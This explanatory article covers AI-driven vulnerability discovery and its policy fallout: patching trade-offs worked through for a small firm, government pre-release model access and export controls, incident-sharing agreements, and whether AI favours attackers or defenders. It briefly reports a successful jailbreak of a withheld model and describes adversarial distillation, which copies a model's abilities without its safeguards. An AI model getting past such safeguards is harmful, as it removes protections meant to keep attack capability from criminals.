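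Hurried patching seems to have caused an outage at the US National Security Agency. The Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the director of national intelligence blamed the agency's November outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase had outages in the same week, but the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked. The NSA case is a warning about hurried patching, but it doesn't show that hurried patching caused the other outages.

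The Hacker News notes that AI-written patches can contain new flaws. Maintainers who accept them without careful review save time at first but may have to issue another patch later.

Owners can reduce the cost of patching quickly by skipping tests only when the expected loss from waiting is larger than the expected loss from a faulty update. Suppose an untested update has a 2% chance of stopping Harrow's dispatch system, which would cost $20,000. The expected loss is $400. If waiting a week for tests adds a 1% chance of a break-in that costs $100,000, the expected loss from waiting is $1,000, so Harrow should install the update at once. For an internal payroll server that outsiders can't reach, the added chance might be only 0.1%. Waiting would then cost $100 on average, and Harrow should test first. CISA similarly advises owners to patch the highest-risk flaws first and consider removing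 a system that can't be patched promptly.

### Pre-release access and export controls

Governments can also try to influence which models reach the public, and when. A June 2026 executive order in the United States called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Officials could use that time to test a model's hacking ability and prepare their own networks. Maintainers took about 15 days on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so 30 days could be useful, though not long enough for everyone to install the patches.

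The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But in the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best product for nearly three weeks has good reason to treat a voluntary request as mandatory.

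The withdrawal probably denied attackers little, because weaker models could find the same flaws. The government's defenders can point out, though, that it had a report of a successful jailbreak and couldn't be sure how serious it was. If it was as dangerous as feared, waiting for a full investigation could have let criminals use it. A published test for such decisions would have helped both sides. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so companies and outside experts couldn't judge whether its criteria were sensible.

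Controls on models also don't affect copies that are already public. Meserole is particularly worried about adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers without permission. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards. Meserole says efforts to protect US infrastructure will fail unless the government also addresses adversarial distillation. This claim is too strong, because a patched server resists an exploit no matter which model wrote it. Slowing the spread of strong models would still give owners more time to patch.

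### Sharing warnings about incidents

A warning from one victim can help others fix the same weakness before the attacker reaches them. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

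Their absence leaves a large gap, but other channels fill part of it. Google and Meta belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Meserole argues that governments should strengthen such channels instead of building new ones, because trust takes time to develop. Companies also need to know what competition and export laws allow them to share, and whether information they give to the government could become public.

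This advice is reasonable, though it comes from an industry body. The most useful alert for a small organisation would arrive within hours and contain one clear instruction, such as disconnecting the print server. Diplomatic declarations and private agreements between AI developers don't get such alerts to schools or hospitals by themselves, so agencies such as CISA still have to pass the warnings on.

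### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

In the short run, AI probably favours attackers, at least against organisations with weak defences. Anthropic is optimistic about the long run but expects a dangerous interim period in which models find flaws quickly and people patch them slowly. Attackers can also accept more mistakes, because they can move on if an exploit crashes a victim's server, while a defender who installs a faulty patch has to deal with the damage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which fits this view.

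Defenders may be better placed than attackers in the long run because they can examine software before anyone else sees it. A developer with a strong model can remove flaws before release, and one fix can protect every customer. Anthropic therefore thinks its models could eventually give defenders a "durable advantage".

Whether this happens depends partly on how thoroughly developers remove flaws. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker's model finds ten of them at random. If the developer has already fixed 80, the attacker still has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. If the developer has fixed 99, the chance falls to 10%. Most of the benefit comes from fixing the last 20 flaws, so defenders could spend years fixing flaws before attacks on that program become much harder.

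If attackers' and defenders' models tend to find the same flaws, the clean-up reduces risk sooner, because defenders will have fixed the flaws attackers would have found. There is some evidence of this overlap. VulnCheck's comparison found that the number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in early November, though part of the increase may come from how Anthropic updates the ledger. The same overlap makes a backlog of unfixed flaws more dangerous.

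Developers are writing more software with AI, and some of it will contain new flaws that could also undo some of the progress. Old equipment may never receive a patch, and stolen passwords would still work.

The advantage is also likely to be uneven. Mozilla can find a flaw in Firefox, fix it and send the update to its users, but a small water company may depend on old equipment and have nobody to install updates. Meserole expects such operators to be especially exposed. Anthropic has started a programme that sends models and engineers to help defend infrastructure, but it can't send engineers to every firm like Harrow.

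For small organisations, the most practical option may be to have a provider do the patching. PaperCut, for example, also offers a cloud version of its product. Using it would protect Harrow from its own patching delays, but the provider would hold many customers' systems in one place, so an intruder who broke in could reach all of them at once, much as the SolarWinds attackers reached many customers through a routine update.
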